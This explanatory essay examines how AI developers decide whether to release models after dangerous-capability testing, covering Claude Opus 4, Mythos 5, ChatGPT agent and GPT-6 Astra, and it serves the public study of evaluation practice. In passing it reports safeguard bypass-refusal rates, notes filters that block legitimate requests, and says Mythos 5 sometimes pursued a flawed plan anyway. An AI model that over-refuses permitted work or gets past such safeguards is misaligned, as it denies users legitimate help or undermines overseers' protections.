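No US federal law requires testing for these risks. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that promises internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, along with audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super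 Intelligence Force'*, its charter raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

Congress has considered going further. One bill would write the American centre's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. This would protect the centre from being quietly sidelined but wouldn't require any company to submit a model. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Leading developers would have to hire these auditors but could still release a model without following their recommendations.

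## From test results to a release decision

A model's developer usually decides whether to release it, even if someone else tested it. Test results rarely settle that decision, because most tests are much better at showing that a model is harmless than at showing that it is dangerous.

### Ruling out and ruling in

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explains that it designed most of its tests to rule out dangerous abilities, which means showing that the model lacks them. Tests that rule an ability in, by showing that the model has it, are harder to build and typically involve trials with people.

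Take an invented test that 95% of dangerous models pass, along with 60% of harmless ones. It might cover textbook knowledge that a model would need in order to help an attacker but that many harmless models also have. Suppose the testers start with the belief that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. For 1,000 such models, they would expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
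| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

A pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 190 ÷ 670, or about 28%. A fail lowers it to 10 ÷ 330, or about 3%. Failing is strong evidence that a model is harmless, since dangerous models hardly ever fail, but passing is only weak evidence of danger because most harmless models pass too.

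With a harder test, a pass could instead be stronger evidence than a fail. If 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones passed it, a pass would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 67%, but a fail would lower it only to 14%.

The 3% also depends on good elicitation. If testers used poor tools and 30% of dangerous models failed the easy test, a fail would leave a 16% chance that the model is dangerous. The result also depends on how likely the testers thought danger was before the test. After a pass on the easy test, someone who began at 50% would be at 61% and a colleague who began at 20% would be at 28%, so they could disagree about releasing the model even if they agreed on every detail of the test.

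Passing several easy tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests are fairly independent. Four independent passes would raise the 20% to 61%. But a harmless model that knows a lot of biology will probably pass all four, so the later passes would add little to the first.

### Acting without proof: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 gave mixed results.

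| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of novices planning an attack | Up to 2.8 times the internet-only score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% (within five attempts) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
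| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The trial result of 2.53 was below 2.8, Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for each group's average score. If these margins are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

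Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. These included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and over 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The test results were part of the reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also already decided to protect its next most advanced model more strictly, even if it hadn't determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to learn from using them.

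Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't rule out that the new Claude model was risky, but wasn't claiming to know that it was (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic said it might remove the stricter safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, kept the older protections. Novices who used an earlier, probably less capable version of it scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet. On the two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic pointed out that both scores were below the 80% that would rule in the danger. But its own rules required scores below 50% to rule the danger out, so these two results did not support keeping the older protections, although its other tests did.

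Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry despite having no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. An OpenAI staff member said that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The protections included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review.

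The agent's ability to browse the web made its test scores harder to interpret, because a model that can look up the answers can score well without being able to solve the problems itself.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI made the same precautionary judgement about GPT-5 the following month, in nearly the same words.

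Both companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, but the companies acted because they couldn't show that the model was unable to do it. In the invented example, a developer that followed this policy would apply protections to all 670 models that passed the easy test, although only 190 of them were dangerous.

### The close judgement on Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic was treating new models as capable of helping novices with known weapons unless it had compelling evidence that they weren't. It was harder to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

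The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

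Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could replace rare expertise. But if all six teams were equally likely to do well, non-specialist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time. Every team used the model, so the exercise also can't show that the specialists would have won without it.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants on a test of designing genetic sequences. Its predictions about harmless viruses used in gene therapy were also the best of any model tested. Anthropic describes these skills as "necessary but insufficient" for designing something dangerous, so a low score would be reassuring, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could do it.

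But reviewers found that Mythos 5 mostly recombined published knowledge and rarely produced a new idea. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway. In a trial where five teams planned a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic also gave less weight to the impressive results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because many users lack the expertise to get the best from a model. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply to almost any model and any score. If Anthropic had specified beforehand how much to discount a good result, outsiders could judge whether it had been consistent.

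The wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic had revised it only a month earlier, from assisting expert teams to replacing a world-leading specialist. According to the same system card, Mythos 5 could "likely accelerate" expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds a lot like the older threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but the timing makes it harder to tell whether the company adjusted the threshold to suit the model.

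Anthropic gave the unrestricted model only to selected partners. It released Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, to the public. It would probably have had to do something similar if it had judged that the model crossed the threshold. It still thought a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model.

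### A positive finding for GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Here OpenAI claimed that the model had the dangerous ability, unlike in the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

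The claim that a model is dangerous is easier to support with tests in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that finds an unknown flaw in real software and writes a working program to exploit it has done part of what an attacker would do. Few harmless models could do this, so a pass is strong evidence of danger. In biology, testers have to infer the danger from written plans and harmless substitutes.

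OpenAI acted before it had settled Astra's rating. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires protections during development for models at the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

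OpenAI then gave the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders. In tests of its safeguards against bypass attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so the limits on who can use those features also matter.

Developers can save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic relied partly on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one, and an overall comparison could miss a particular skill at which the new model is better. Anthropic had warned in the Claude Opus 4 system card of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

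### The costs of the two errors

A developer can release a dangerous model with too little protection, or restrict a harmless one that would have helped people. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and R the benefit that people would lose if it isn't. Restricting the model is then worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × R.

To justify restricting the model, M has to be at least about 2.5 times R after a pass on the easy test (p = 28%) and at least 32 times R after a fail (p = 3%). A developer that fears a pandemic might reasonably restrict the model in both cases. The formula is simplified because it ignores the loss to legitimate users when a dangerous model is restricted.

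The balance depends on the kind of restriction. Suppose a filter prevents 80% of the harm and removes 5% of the benefit to harmless users, while withholding the model prevents all the harm and removes all the benefit. At p = 28%, the filter is worthwhile if M is more than about 0.16 times R, but withholding the model is better than filtering it only if M is more than 12 times R. This helps explain why companies add filters on weak evidence but seldom withhold a model. Developers of open-weight models have no effective filter, so they face the harder choice between releasing the model and withholding it.

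Filters can still block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. It had put broad coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

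The rice exercise illustrates both errors. If two people with Mythos 5 can do months of work on crop disease in two days, the ability that worries Anthropic could also help farmers, and a filter that blocks such work would deprive them of it. Network defenders face a similar loss. CSIS cites a government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches. It argues that policy should make sure defenders can use such models before attackers do, rather than restrict the models too tightly.

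Caution is reasonable while testing continues, because a company can later remove an unnecessary filter but nobody can undo an epidemic. This argument is weaker if the testing never reaches a conclusion. A year after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a much more capable model had crossed the lower biological threshold. Its system card for Mythos 5 explains that the company may analyse this question in less detail once it has the necessary protections in place, because less then depends on the answer.

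That makes sense for Anthropic, which would keep the filters either way. But a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines, or a developer about to publish the weights of an equally capable model, would still want to know whether the danger is real. Anthropic is best placed to find out, but has little reason to pay for an expensive trial whose result wouldn't change what it does.

### Developers as judges of their own models

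The company that releases a model and earns money from it usually also writes the thresholds, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, collect comments from colleagues, and pass both to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination.

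A team under pressure to launch can affect the outcome without falsifying anything. It can stop looking for better prompts once a score is safely low, or choose the more reassuring of two reasonable interpretations. There can also be pressure to overstate the risk, because a company may gain attention by announcing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites worse cases from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured evidence that its painkiller Vioxx was dangerous for the heart.

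All four decisions led to extra protections, which cost money and annoyed customers, and in two cases the company acted without claiming to have proof. The decisions therefore don't show that the companies simply chose whatever suited them. But the companies chose to publicise these decisions, and a developer that never ran a serious test would have had no difficult decision to report. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models. Anthropic has exposed itself to more criticism partly because it has published more.

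Developers respond mainly by involving outsiders. The consultancy Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and sent biosecurity specialists to question the model for three days. SecureBio supplied several of the tests. METR examined whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic also shares its full assessment, including results too sensitive to publish, with some outside testers.

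These arrangements make it harder to miss or hide a problem, but they leave the decision with the company. Anthropic still runs most of its evaluations itself, and it can invite an outside tester and then disagree with the findings. A tester that depends on the company for payment or access may hesitate to object in public. Outside involvement doesn't guarantee independent grading either. In one exercise with Mythos 5, the experts who had guided the model in writing attack scenarios also judged whether the scenarios were feasible.

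It would help if outside testers wrote down, before seeing any results, which scores would lead them to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold. If the developer later reached a different conclusion, it would have to explain why. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it could no longer change the standard without anyone noticing.

### What outsiders need in order to check

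Even a company that does everything else right will struggle to convince readers if its report leaves out the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and other organisations, sets out what a developer should publish about benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

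| Group | Number of criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, which scores would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded them, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
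| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would overturn it, likely future results, time for review, and disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, a test that people graded doesn't need a description of an automatic grader.

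The criteria on interpretation are probably the most useful for judging a release decision. A developer has to say which results would have changed its mind and whether it registered them in advance. For Mythos 5, Anthropic listed scores it would consider notable, and the model reached several. But none of the listed scores, alone or combined, would have meant the model had crossed CB-2. Readers can follow Anthropic's reasons, but they can't tell how much better the model would have had to do for the company to decide differently.

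Another criterion is how much time staff had to consider the results before the release. A careful analysis deserves more trust if staff had three weeks to do it than if they had two days. Reporting disagreements matters for the same reason. If four of five experts thought a model was below a threshold and one thought it was above, a report that gave only the majority's view would make the decision look easier than it was.

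OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when a test has few questions. The intervals measure how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but not how much the score would change with different questions. A reader who didn't know this could take a small difference between two models too seriously.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so an accurate description of a useless test could earn full marks, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. The standard covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on trials with people. It also doesn't assess whether a company's security works. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's system card, complains that outsiders have practically no way to disprove a company's claim that it protects its models well. Checking such a claim would require an audit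 inside the company.

Some details should stay secret. Under STREAM, developers don't have to publish instructions for critical steps of an attack or little-known facts about particular pathogens, and they can black out the dangerous parts of the sample question they provide. Anthropic also declines to say which attack scenarios worry it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. That is reasonable, although it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has tested for the right scenarios.

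For such cases, STREAM proposes that the developer show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. The statement would need to be specific enough that the reviewers would have to defend it, such as "we saw all 200 questions and agree that a score of 40% rules out the ability", because "we reviewed the assessment" could mean that they read a summary. The reviewers would also need the right to publish their disagreement, since the developer could otherwise leave out an unfavourable statement without readers knowing.
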